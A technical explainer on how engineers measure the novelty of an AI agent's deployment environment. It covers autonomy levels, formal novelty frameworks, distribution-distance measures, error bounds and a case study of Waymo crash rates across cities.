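# Measuring how new a deployment environment is before trusting an AI agent in it

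## What makes a deployment environment new to an agent

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and changes the surroundings by acting. Examples include a robot that carries bins through a warehouse and a language model that books travel through a web browser. Developers train and test an agent in some settings and then put it to work in another, its deployment environment. This environment consists of what the agent observes, what it can do, how the setting responds and who else acts in it. Novelty is any difference between the deployment environment and the agent's training experience (all the data and interaction it learned from), whether or not that difference harms performance.

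An agent's success in training and testing is weak evidence of how it will perform in a setting that resembles neither, so engineers want to measure how new a setting is before deployment. Their methods include measuring the distance between environments, measuring scenario coverage (the share of a defined set of situations that the test or training data contain), and running detectors while the agent works. A setting's difficulty is related to its novelty but separate from it, and is measured without reference to any agent's training. All of this work depends on what counts as new, and researchers disagree about that.

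### Environments, training experience and shift

Researchers describe an environment by its states, observations, actions and transition rules. A state is the full condition of the environment at one moment. In a warehouse, it includes the position of every shelf, pallet and person, the grip of the floor and the charge in the robot's battery. The agent receives only an observation, which its sensors produce from the state, and picks an action, such as a braking command. Transition rules determine the next state from the current state and the action, sometimes with an element of chance. For the travel-booking model, the state includes the airline's database, the observation is the page on the screen, the actions are clicks and keystrokes, and the transition rules are the website's code.

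Developers train an agent in a few of the many environments where it might work, and the agent visits only some of the possible states in each. A warehouse robot may therefore never have seen a forklift reverse out of a blind aisle, either because the training warehouses had no forklifts or because they had plenty but none reversed while the robot was passing. Statisticians call data out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different probability distribution than the training data. The reversing forklift is OOD in the first case, but in the second it is a rare event from a familiar distribution, although the robot may handle it no better.

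Distribution shifts come in several kinds. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct response to each input does not. For example, the new warehouse has dimmer lamps, but the robot should still steer around the shelves. Under a dynamics change, the environment responds to the agent's actions differently than it did in training, as when the robot slides further on a polished floor after the same braking command. This difference affects measurement because dim lamps show up in a single camera image, while a polished floor may not.

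Designers also specify a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work, such as places, weather and speeds. The robot's ODD might be dry indoor floors and speeds of no more than 1.5 metres a second. An ODD describes where designers intend the system to work, which can differ from what it experienced in training. For example, a dry indoor warehouse with mirrored walls is within the robot's ODD but may be unlike anything the robot has encountered.

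Studies of novelty detectors often report two statistics. A detector gives each case a score, with higher scores for less familiar cases. The AUROC is the probability that it scores a random novel case above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar cases flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of novel ones. If that rate is 20%, a robot that checks one image a second will raise about 720 false alarms in an hour of ordinary work.

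### How much an agent may do alone

The practical reason to measure novelty is to decide how much autonomy to give an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's remaining role. It illustrates all five with the same agent, a model that can operate a computer, browse, run code and write documents, and the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

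| Level | The user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search queries and code completions while the user plans and does the work | Everything; the agent acts only on request or approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share while the user works on the rest | Can edit the plan and take over any task |
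| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, asking the user which literature to explore | Can give feedback or pause the agent, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a login screen, a missing key or a consequential step | Approves, refuses or supplies credentials |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report without asking anything | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

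Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy because it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined chore. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends on the agent's tools. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

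For governance, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. A third party would issue a certificate stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and its operational environment. A change to either can invalidate the certificate. Their example is an agent that moves from a document editor to a collaborative whiteboard, where the agent and the user have new kinds of task to divide between them. Renewal could be faster when the changes are minor, but they don't give a way to measure whether a change of environment is minor. An autonomy gate, a rule that raises or lowers the autonomy level according to a measurement, would need such a measure.

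The computer scientist Pat Langley uses the word autonomy more broadly, to include the range of environments a system can handle. In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022), he grants that a thermostat is autonomous, but only in a very narrow context, and places humans at the far end of the scale because they can revise their model of the world and sometimes even their goals. Under either usage, permission to work unsupervised means little unless it specifies the environment.

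### Novelty in the world, in the observations and in the agent

Thousands of papers deal with anomalies, out-of-distribution data and unknown classes, and they use these terms inconsistently. In *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) tried to write one definition that covers all of them and applies to image recognition, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. They mainly distinguish between what is new in the world, what is new in the sensor data, and what is new according to the agent.

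A world novelty is a state of the world that differs enough from every state encountered so far. To make "enough" precise, the framework needs a dissimilarity function *D*, which returns zero or a positive number for any two states, and a threshold *δ*. A state *w′* is a world novelty when

min *D*(*w*, *w′*) > *δ*,

where the minimum runs over all past states *w*. Even the most similar past state, in other words, lies beyond the threshold. The past states form a record of what the agent has encountered, which is kept outside the agent and has nothing to do with what it remembers. Only an oracle, an imagined observer with complete information, could consult that record and establish that a state is truly new.

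Observation novelty has the same form, with its own dissimilarity function and threshold, but this function compares states only after the sensors (the "perceptual operator") have turned them into observations. Agent novelty depends on how the agent processes an observation. The observation counts as novel if the agent cannot match it to any of its internal states, or matches it to a state reserved for things it does not recognise. A new type of trolley is therefore not an agent novelty for a robot that confidently mistakes it for a shelf.

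Boult and colleagues measure harm separately, as regret, which is the loss an action brings minus the loss the best available action would have brought. They again compute it at three places. World regret requires the full truth about the world, so again only an oracle has it. Observation regret is based on the best agent that works from the sensor data. Agent regret is the actual agent's regret, which can exceed observation regret if the agent is poor. All three can be known only after the fact, because nobody can know the risk of an unknown state until it becomes known.

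### Three changes in a warehouse

Suppose a robot learned to carry bins in one warehouse and starts work in another. Its observations come from its camera and wheel sensors. The state of the world also includes things no camera registers, such as the floor's friction.

The new building's walls are dark green, while the old building's were white. If the dissimilarity functions account for appearance, the green walls are a world novelty and an observation novelty. The robot steers by floor markings, so its deliveries continue as before and regret stays near zero. Boult and colleagues call this a managed novelty. If the robot also notices the change, the novelty is unanimous, meaning that it is present in the world, the observations and the agent. Otherwise, it is an ignored novelty.

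The framework also lets an engineer leave wall colour out of the dissimilarity function, because the function depends on the task and two different states may have zero dissimilarity if they are identical for the task's purposes. The repainted wall would then not be a novelty. But Boult and colleagues warn against deciding in advance what matters to a task. A warehouse robot may have learned, without its designers' knowledge, to judge its position by the brightness of the walls, in which case the new paint would cause collisions.

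The floor of the new building is slippery but looks like the old floor in a photograph, so a dissimilarity function that compares single images returns zero. By this measure, the floor is an imperceptible novelty, meaning that it is new in the world but not in the observations. It is also harmful, with high world regret, because an oracle that knew the friction would brake earlier than the robot does. An agent limited to single images could not know to do so, which keeps observation regret low. The large disagreement between the two regrets makes the floor a nuisance novelty as well, which Boult and colleagues advise researchers to avoid or at least account for when they design evaluations.

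The slippery floor counts as new if the function compares sequences of observations. After the robot tries to brake once, its wheel sensors and camera show it half a metre beyond where it would have stopped in training, and that sequence resembles nothing in its experience. Boult and colleagues define observation novelty broadly enough to allow reasoning over consecutive states. However, this comparison can't detect the slippery floor until the robot has skidded.

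In a third case, nothing in the building has changed, but a fault puts a band of noise across the camera image. Boult and colleagues call this a faux novelty, because the observation is unlike any earlier one although the world is familiar. It can still cause harm, since the noise may hide a pallet, or the robot may stop and block an aisle for no reason.

Whether a broken camera changes the world depends on how the framework represents sensors. In the published version, the condition of the sensors is part of the world state, so a broken camera changes that state, and the dissimilarity function determines whether the change counts. In a preprint of the same work, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021), Boult and colleagues instead let the perceptual operator vary over time, which leaves the world state unchanged. The preprint's approach fits the plain description of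 the fault better. It also helps an operator choose the right fix, because a sensor fault calls for a technician, while a new kind of floor calls for more training.

### Novelty as a change to the environment

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, first describes environments and then defines novelty as a transformation that turns one environment into another. His running example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water. When it enters a new region, unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers, its sonar is distorted and, near a volcanic vent, chemical reactions degrade its batteries.

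In this account, an environment has a setting in space and time, structures that occupy it, processes that change the structures, and constraints on what can happen. Each has its own kind of transformation. Spatio-temporal transformations change the extent of the setting or the fields that vary across it, such as salinity, currents or road traction. The slippery warehouse floor is an example. Structural transformations add or remove kinds of object or change their attributes, as new paint does. Process transformations add, remove or change mechanisms, for example by adding hailstorms or creating a blind spot in an agent's perception. Constraint transformations change natural laws, other agents' goals or social norms, as when a warehouse gives forklifts the right of way over robots.

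DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme on the problem. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novel situations as those that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. The programme used a ranked list of kinds of novelty, which DARPA presented as a prototype that might have too many levels, too few, or levels in the wrong order. Langley counted nine kinds in DARPA's first presentation. By January 2022 the list had eight levels in three groups. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) sets out these levels and then translates them into formal logic.

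Levels 1 to 3 concern single entities (objects, other agents, and those agents' actions). Levels 4 and 5 concern the static relations and dynamic interactions between entities. Levels 6 to 8 concern complex phenomena (the environment as a whole, other agents' goals, and events that nobody causes on purpose). *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of every level in a version of *Angry Birds*, a video game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs. In a single-entity example, a fan appears and blows objects off their paths. In an example involving several entities, the slingshot moves from the left side of the scene to the right. In an example of a complex phenomenon, gravity turns upside down.

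Molineaux and colleagues report that the levels need not follow any order and are called a "hierarchy" only for historical reasons, so a higher level is not necessarily harder. They leave it to future research to determine which classes of novelty are hard for which agents. DARPA had hoped for quantitative measures that would match the difficulty that novelty imposes on AI systems, and Langley drew from the early ranking a testable hypothesis that agents recover more easily from changes to structures than from changes to processes. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page lists the programme as complete.

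The categories have also varied between papers. Gamage and colleagues put interactions at level 4 and relations at level 5, the reverse of the order in Molineaux and colleagues. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) puts "rules" at level 6, where others put the environment. NovPhy's object-level example is a change of colour, but under the formal test of Molineaux and colleagues, an attribute counts only if it affects the environment's dynamics or the measure of performance, so a purely decorative change does not count.

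The classifications disagree most about a broken sensor. Boult and colleagues treat it as a novelty of observation in a familiar world. Langley counts perception among the environment's processes, so a new blind spot transforms the environment. Chadwick and colleagues, who write about an AI-controlled fighter jet, put a sensor that goes silent under "relations" and a sensor that transmits false data under "interactions". Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot describe what an agent can observe, so they cannot classify a change in it, such as a broken sensor.

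That gap illustrates a general objection that Boult and colleagues raise against theories like Langley's. They argue that any set of transformations one can enumerate over worlds one has defined is itself a closed world, and so must leave something out. Molineaux and colleagues can generate infinitely many novelties, but these don't include every possible novelty, such as the failed sensor. Molineaux and colleagues fairly object in return that if novelty depends on an agent's past, two agents with different pasts never face the "same" novelty, so nobody can compare how well they cope. Transformations are therefore better for building tests, and researchers now make similar controlled changes to the software environments in which language-model agents work. But deciding whether to trust a particular agent in a particular place requires taking that agent's experience into account.

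### Novelty relative to an agent and a task

Chadwick and colleagues write that a thing "is not novel in and of itself", only in comparison with something else. Suppose an agent's model of the world sets the maximum range of enemy missiles at 50 km, and a missile flies 51 km. The missile is technically novel to that agent, though probably not in a way that matters. It is routine to an agent whose training included ranges up to 60 km.

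Test designers can easily overlook that novelty depends on the agent. To create novel missiles at three grades of difficulty, Chadwick and colleagues propose drawing the range from normal distributions with means of 50, 55 and 60 km. For the agent with the 50 km limit, half of the draws from the "easy" distribution would fall below the limit and would not be novel. The distributions are sensible descriptions of missiles, but they describe novelty only in relation to a particular agent.

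The task matters as much. A slippery floor is dangerous to a robot that carries glass at full speed but hardly matters to one that moves slowly and counts stock. Gamage and colleagues wanted to test whether agents adapt to novelty, so they designed every novel task so that no solution avoids the novelty's effects. They give the example of a bowling lane that has become slippery, which the ball must cross to knock down the pins. Real warehouses aren't designed this way, and much of what is new in them will lie off the robot's path.

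In the framework of Boult and colleagues, the record of past states grows as the agent works and includes everything the agent has encountered. The slippery floor is therefore new on the first morning but not on the second. That is reasonable for an agent that learns on the job. But a robot with fixed software will skid on the second morning just as it did on the first, so its regret is the same even though the floor no longer counts as new. For such a robot, the environment should be compared with its training experience, meaning the data and interaction from which it learned, rather than with everything it has encountered.

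### Why the definitions yield no single number

A single figure for how new a warehouse is depends on which quantities describe it and in what units. Suppose an engineer describes a warehouse by the brightness of its walls, on a scale from 0 to 255, and by its floor's coefficient of friction. The repainting lowers brightness from 200 to 80, a change of 120, and the slippery floor lowers friction from 0.6 to 0.2, a change of 0.4. By straight-line distance, the repainting is 300 times as novel as the slippery floor. Now suppose the engineer records braking distance in millimetres instead of friction. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second and braking as hard as the floor's grip allows needs about 191 mm to stop on the old floor and 574 mm on the new one. The change is 383, which makes the same slippery floor about three times as novel as the repainting.

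Boult and colleagues proposed a remedy for the problem of units and tried it on CartPole, a standard simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and its rate of change, but not gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of its own push. To compare two worlds, they start both from the same observed condition, apply the same action, and measure how far apart the next observations are. They use the actions of an agent that is optimal in the first world and the conditions that agent meets in the second, then average the squared differences. The result is the error in the agent's predictions when it moves from one world to the other, and variables that don't affect anything observable don't contribute to it.

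They then changed the hidden variables while the agent went on assuming the old values. Dissimilarity grew with the size of the change, both for the strength of the push and for a steady sideways force on the cart, so it worked as a measure of novelty but not as a measure of harm. Performance held over a wide range of push strengths and suffered only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole out of bounds. Reasonable changes in gravity and pole length did no damage either. The sideways force did reduce performance, and a larger force reduced it more, because a sideways force changes which way the agent should push, whereas a stronger push does not.

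CartPole is a toy problem, and the agent in this experiment was a hand-built controller that had two actions and looked one step ahead. An agent that had to choose how hard to push would probably lose more performance if the strength of its pushes changed. But one clear case is enough to show that a large dissimilarity can occur with no loss of performance. The remedy also has drawbacks, because the figure now depends on the reference agent that supplies the actions, and it is not symmetric, so the distance from the old warehouse to the new one can differ from the distance back.

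Regret concerns the task directly, but it is known too late to help decide whether the robot should start work, and it leaves out losses that no agent could have avoided. In CartPole, a sideways force greater than the agent's push brings the pole down whatever the agent does. An agent that does as well as the best possible agent there has zero regret, even though the pole falls. An operator would want to know about such an environment before anything else.

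Langley suggests another possibility when he compares the number of changes made to an environment with the distance between two tasks. That number depends on how the environment is described. Inverting gravity counts as one change, while repainting 400 shelves counts as 400 if the description records each shelf's colour separately, or as one if it has a single entry for the colour of all shelves. Molineaux and colleagues concede that such choices by human designers have sometimes moved a change from one category of the hierarchy to another.

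Boult and colleagues accept that each choice of dissimilarity functions, thresholds, sensors and regrets defines a different theory of novelty, and they count infinitely many such theories for any given task. Even a complete theory of this kind classifies one state of the world at a time, while a deployment environment contains many. For example, a warehouse in which one of forty loading bays is wet is hardly new on average but very new at its worst point. An operator has reason to use the average when worried about late deliveries, but not when worried about people being hurt in the loading bay.

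## Distance between training and deployment environments

A warehouse has too many possible states to assess one at a time, so an engineer measures how new it is by comparing a collection of observations from it with one from the training environment. Suppose a robot's developers have 10,000 camera images from the warehouse where it trained, and a cart with the same camera has taken another 10,000 in the warehouse where it will work. Several standard measures can express the difference between the two collections as a single number before the robot makes its first delivery. Most need only the images. Measures that also compare the effects of actions need more data, but they can detect changes that images don't show, such as a slippery floor.

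### The classifier test

One way to compare the collections is to train a model to tell them apart. The engineer labels each training image 0 and each deployment image 1, mixes them and puts half of the mixture aside. A classifier learns from the other half to predict the label. The engineer then measures how often it errs on the images set aside, and converts this error *e* into the proxy distance:

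2(1 − 2*e*).

A classifier that is wrong half the time does no better than chance, so the distance is 0. An error rate of 10% gives a distance of 1.6, and a perfect classifier gives 2, the maximum. The method comes from *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006). *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) applies it with either a linear classifier or a deeper neural network.

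The distance is twice the gap between two shares, which are the share of images from the new warehouse that the classifier correctly assigns to it and the share of other images that the classifier wrongly assigns to it. If those shares are 90% and 10%, the classifier's error is 10%, the gap is 0.8 and the distance is 1.6. In theory, the distance uses the largest gap that any classifier of a chosen kind could achieve. Finding that classifier is usually too hard to compute, so the engineer uses the one they managed to train, and the result is called a "proxy" for the theoretical distance.

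The two collections must be the same size. If 90% of the images came from the old warehouse, a classifier that labelled every image "old" would be wrong on only 10%, and the measured distance would be 1.6 even if the two buildings were identical. Each recorded run should also go entirely into one half of the mixture, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical and a classifier can succeed by recognising particular runs if their frames appear in both halves.

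Even a careful test misjudges the two changes from the previous section. The harmless green walls let a classifier separate the warehouses perfectly, so the test gives the maximum distance of 2. With the dangerous slippery floor, the classifier does no better than chance, and the distance is zero. The test also can't rank changes once the classifier's error reaches zero, so a slightly darker wall and a different kind of building are then both at distance 2.

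### Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy

The Wasserstein distance does take account of how far apart the images are. Suppose the engineer pairs each training image with one deployment image so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q*, the general definition is

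*W*(*P*, *Q*) = min E[*d*(*x*, *y*)],

where *d* is the distance between two single images, E is the average, and the minimum runs over all ways of matching *P* with *Q*.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on similarities instead. The engineer chooses a kernel *k*, a function that gives two images a high value if they are alike. A common choice is exp(−*d*²/2*ℓ*²), which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length *ℓ*. Then

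MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* and *x′* are random training images and *y* and *y′* are random deployment images. MMD is large when images resemble others from their own warehouse much more than they resemble images from the other one.

The table below applies all three measures to the simplest case, in which each image is a single number, the brightness of the walls. The old warehouse has a brightness of 200 throughout, the robot spends equal time in each of forty loading bays, and *ℓ* is 50.

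| Change in the new warehouse | Proxy distance | Wasserstein distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All walls darken from 200 to 190 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| All walls darken from 200 to 80 | 2 | 120 | 1.37 |
| One bay in forty darkens from 200 to 80 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.03 |
| The floor becomes slippery but looks the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can distinguish slightly darkened images from heavily darkened ones, but both depend on how the engineer measures the distance between two images. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because moving the camera a few centimetres changes nearly all of them. Engineers therefore usually compare features, which are numbers that a neural network extracts from each image. The choice of network determines which changes affect the measured distance.

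A change confined to one bay barely affects any of the measures, because they average over the whole building. Scoring images individually can recover some of this information. In *Novelty-based Generalization Evaluation for Traffic Light Detection*, Shekar, Lake and colleagues (2022) scored each traffic light in a test set by how unusual it was relative to the training data, and weighted the detectors' performance by that score. On one dataset, with equal numbers of lights of low, medium and high novelty, the SSD detector was more accurate than the FRCNN detector (0.65 against 0.60), but FRCNN scored higher after weighting (0.33 against 0.23).

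### Distances between decision processes

A measure has to compare what actions do to detect the slippery floor. Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines as the states, actions and transition rules described earlier, plus a reward function. The reward function gives each step a numerical score, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A discount factor *γ* below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

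The bisimulation metric, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup developed, treats two states as close if the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close. For a state *s* in the old warehouse and *s′* in the new one,

*d*(*s*, *s′*) = max [ |*R*(*s*, *a*) − *R′*(*s′*, *a*)| + *γW*(*T*(*s*, *a*), *T′*(*s′*, *a*)) ],

where the maximum runs over all actions *a*, *R* and *R′* are the rewards, and *T* and *T′* give the probabilities of the next states. *W* is the Wasserstein distance between those probabilities, with *d* itself as the distance between single states. That makes the definition circular, but a computer can solve it by repetition. It starts with every distance at zero. The first pass adds differences in immediate reward, the second adds differences one step later, and so on until the numbers settle.

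A robot that brakes in front of a pallet earns a reward of 1 if it stops in time and delivers its bin, and 0 if it crashes. The delivered and crashed states are therefore at distance 1. The robot crashes 1% of the time in the old warehouse and 21% in the new one. The Wasserstein distance between the outcomes is 0.2, because a fifth of the probability has to move from delivery to crash. Discounting by *γ* = 0.9 puts the two braking states at distance 0.18. Two states that differ only in wall paint are at distance zero, because the paint changes neither the reward nor the outcome of braking. The higher crash rate therefore counts as a larger change than the new paint, as an operator would want.

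The metric's distance between two states is also an upper bound on the difference between their best achievable total discounted rewards. To get one number for the two warehouses, the engineer can take the Wasserstein distance between their starting states. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) concerns such comparisons across processes. *A Cantor-Kantorovich Metric Between Markov Decision Processes with Application to Transfer Learning* (2024) presents another distance, meant for applying what an agent learned in one task to a different one.

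To calculate this distance, the engineer needs the rewards and transition probabilities of the new warehouse. Learning how often a robot skids there, for example, takes either an accurate simulator or trials in which the robot sometimes skids. The calculation is also large, since two warehouses with 1,000 states each have a million pairs of states to compare. And the guarantee applies to the best possible agent in each warehouse, while the operator has a particular robot that learned its behavior in the old warehouse.

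### A bound on error in the new environment

For models that classify, a theorem connects distance to error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a model *h* that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the aisle ahead is clear. They proved that

error of *h* in deployment ≤ error of *h* in training + ½ divergence + *λ*.

The errors here are true error rates for each environment, rather than counts from one sample. The best joint model is the model of the same kind with the lowest combined error in the two environments, and *λ* is that combined error. If *h* errs 2% of the time in the old warehouse, the divergence is 0.1, and the best joint model errs 1% of the time in each warehouse, then *h* errs at most 9% of the time in the new one.

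The bound follows from three inequalities. In the new warehouse, the error rate of *h* is at most the error rate of the best joint model plus the share of images on which the two models disagree. That share can exceed the corresponding share in the old warehouse by at most half the divergence, because the divergence is defined as twice the largest change in disagreement between the warehouses for any two models of the same kind. In the old warehouse, the two models disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share there is at most the sum of their error rates.

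This divergence is related to the proxy distance, but it is defined using classifiers that each mark the images on which two candidate models would disagree. A linear classifier test may miss some of those patterns, so its result can be lower than the divergence in the theorem.

The bound depends on *λ*, which the engineer can't calculate from unlabelled images. Without it, the engineer can't rule out a large error even when the divergence is zero. Suppose yellow tape appears in half of the images in each warehouse. In the old one it means the aisle is closed, and in the new one it marks a crossing where robots may proceed. The images are identically distributed, so the divergence is zero, but a robot that made no errors in the old warehouse gets half of the images wrong in the new one. No model can be right about the tape in both warehouses, so *λ* is 0.5 and the bound correctly allows an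 error of 50%.

Ben-David and colleagues expected the correct answers to differ little between environments in practice. Under covariate shift they don't differ at all, and *λ* is small if one model can handle both sets of inputs. But an engineer can't tell from images alone whether a shift meets these conditions. Checking requires correct answers from the new warehouse, and with enough of them the engineer can measure the robot's error there directly. Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data have to rely on some assumption instead.

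A large distance is hardly more informative. A divergence of 2 adds 100 percentage points, so the bound then allows any error rate, including the near-zero rate of a robot that ignores wall colour. The engineer also has only a finite number of images, which loosens the bound further. For a linear classifier with 100 features and 10,000 images from each warehouse, the theorem's sampling term at 95% confidence is about 1.8, which exceeds the highest possible error rate of 1. A million images from each would reduce the term to about 0.22.

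The theorem also assumes that the images are independent draws from each warehouse. But a working robot's actions affect what it sees next. If it stops too late, it may get wedged between two pallets, in a position the cart never photographed.

### Driving systems in a second city

A driving system can fail often in a new city, and further training can prevent many of those failures. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a system to imitate human drivers in Boston and tested it in simulated traffic in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination in 42% of the nine-second scenarios. They then had copies of the system practice driving among one another in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density. Success rose to over 90% without any recordings of Singapore drivers.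 A measure of distance between the two cities can't capture this improvement, because the cities themselves didn't change.

Appearance matters as well, at least for recognising objects. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on images from Singapore and tested it in Boston, where it scored 10.18 on a standard 100-point accuracy scale. Adding synthetic images that kept the annotated road layouts but imitated Boston's look raised the score to 13.06. Synthetic images generated from descriptions of Singapore raised it only to 11.24, so most of the gain came from matching the target city.

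### City similarity and Waymo's crashes

Testing whether distance predicts failure requires many places, each with a measured distance and a known outcome. Insurers have reason to want this evidence because they must price cover for driverless cars in cities where none has yet driven. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) built a similarity measure for this purpose and tested it on crashes involving Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities.

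Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 small hexagonal cells and described each by its road network, land use, population density, commuting habits and past crashes by human drivers. A small neural network turned each description into 32 numbers. It learned to place cells close together if their human drivers' crash rates were within 10% of each other, and to push other cells apart. Jang averaged these numbers across each city's cells to get one point per city, then converted the distance between two cities into a similarity between 0 and 1. The conversion used the same exponential formula as in the MMD example, with *ℓ* chosen so that the median pair of cities scored 0.5.

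The similarity scores look sensible given the cities' layouts. Boston and San Francisco, both dense and walkable, score 0.87. Austin and Phoenix, which have wide main roads and fewer pedestrians, score 0.91, while Los Angeles scores between 0.53 and 0.60 against San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin.

To measure outcomes, Jang used 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the US road-safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles in four of the cities. Austin and Phoenix, the most similar pair, had the highest and lowest crash rates, at 10.15 and 2.90 per million miles. San Francisco and Los Angeles had a similarity of only 0.54 but nearly equal crash rates of 6.98 and 7.23.

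### Mileage, reporting rules and software

Much of the contrast between Austin and Phoenix comes from the mileage estimates. The regulator's file lists crashes but not miles, so Jang divided the 116 million miles among the cities by their shares of all the miles Waymo had driven by December 2025. Austin's share was 6.3%, but Waymo's service there was young and growing fast, so Austin's share of recent miles was higher.

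EVMagz, a trade site, reported Waymo's mileage in each city up to June 2025, and Waymo has published the totals up to March 2026. Subtracting the earlier figures from the later ones gives a better estimate of the miles driven in those nine months. Jang's crash data cover a slightly longer period, so dividing the crashes by these miles gives rates that are, if anything, too high.

| City | Crashes | Jang's miles (millions) | Jang's crashes per million miles | Miles from city totals (millions) | Crashes per million miles, at most |
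|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 37.2 | 6.8 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 34.2 | 3.9 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 35.4 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12.6 | 5.9 |

On these figures, Austin's crash rate is about 1.5 times that of Phoenix, rather than 3.5 times. Allowing for chance variation in crash counts, the 95% range for that ratio is roughly 1.1 to 2.0, so the two rates probably do differ. Austin's crash rate is still closer to that of Los Angeles than to that of Phoenix, even though Austin's similarity score is higher with Phoenix (0.91) than with Los Angeles (0.60), but the mismatch is much smaller than Jang's figures suggested.

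The kind of crash matters too, because Jang's counts include trivial contact and crashes that other drivers caused. Reporting rules changed in June 2025, the month in which the data begin. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), companies now have to report a crash with no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage only if it involved a single vehicle or the automated car struck something. A city's count therefore depends partly on which kinds of minor crash happen there.

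This problem affects injury crashes less. Over all its miles up to March 2026, Waymo had 0.70 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 0.57 in Phoenix, a smaller gap. Its estimates for human drivers in the same areas are 3.35 and 2.03. Of the four cities, Los Angeles has the second-lowest injury rate for humans but the highest for Waymo. This mismatch is a problem for a similarity measure learned from human crashes, and Jang accepts that the measure may miss risks specific to automated cars, such as trouble around construction zones or emergency vehicles.

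Software is harder to rule out as an explanation. The crash reports name three versions, but about 99% of the reports carry the same version label, and public data doesn't show updates made under that label. If Austin received an update earlier than Phoenix, its effect would look like a difference between the cities. Timing could also make the cities look different, though probably only slightly. Waymo drove 40% of its nine-month Austin mileage in the last three months, compared with 35% in Phoenix, according to the totals it published for December 2025 and March 2026.

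### Predicting a city left out of the data

Jang also tested the similarity by prediction. The test fits a model to three of the cities and calculates the probability the model assigns to the fourth city's crash count. Repeating this for each city and adding the logarithms of the four probabilities gives the held-out log-likelihood, where a number closer to zero means better prediction.

| How the model treats cities | Held-out log-likelihood |
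|---|---|
| All cities share one crash rate | −133.16 |
| Cities differ, and none is more informative about another | −28.19 |
| Cities resemble each other according to human crash rates | −29.57 |
| Cities resemble each other according to the learned similarity | −30.17 |
| Cities resemble each other according to raw street features | −30.23 |

Allowing cities to differ greatly improved the predictions, but adding information about which cities resemble each other did not improve them further. The actual counts were about seven times as probable under the model that treated cities as exchangeable as under the model with the learned similarity. Most of that difference came from Austin, as one would expect if the similarity had led the model to rely on Phoenix. Jang cautions that the ranking of the four better models changed between runs. The scores also depend on estimated miles, which exaggerate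 how unusual Austin is, so repeating the comparison with more accurate mileage data could give a different result.

Jang's forecasts for new cities also seem too low. The medians are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, all far below the lowest rate in any observed city. This is probably because the formula for a new city omits the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the dominant version multiplies the crash rate by about six, and restoring that factor would raise the medians to roughly 4.2, 6.0 and 7.2. The forecasts are also very uncertain. Miami's 95% interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3, so its crash rate could be far below Phoenix's or above Austin's.

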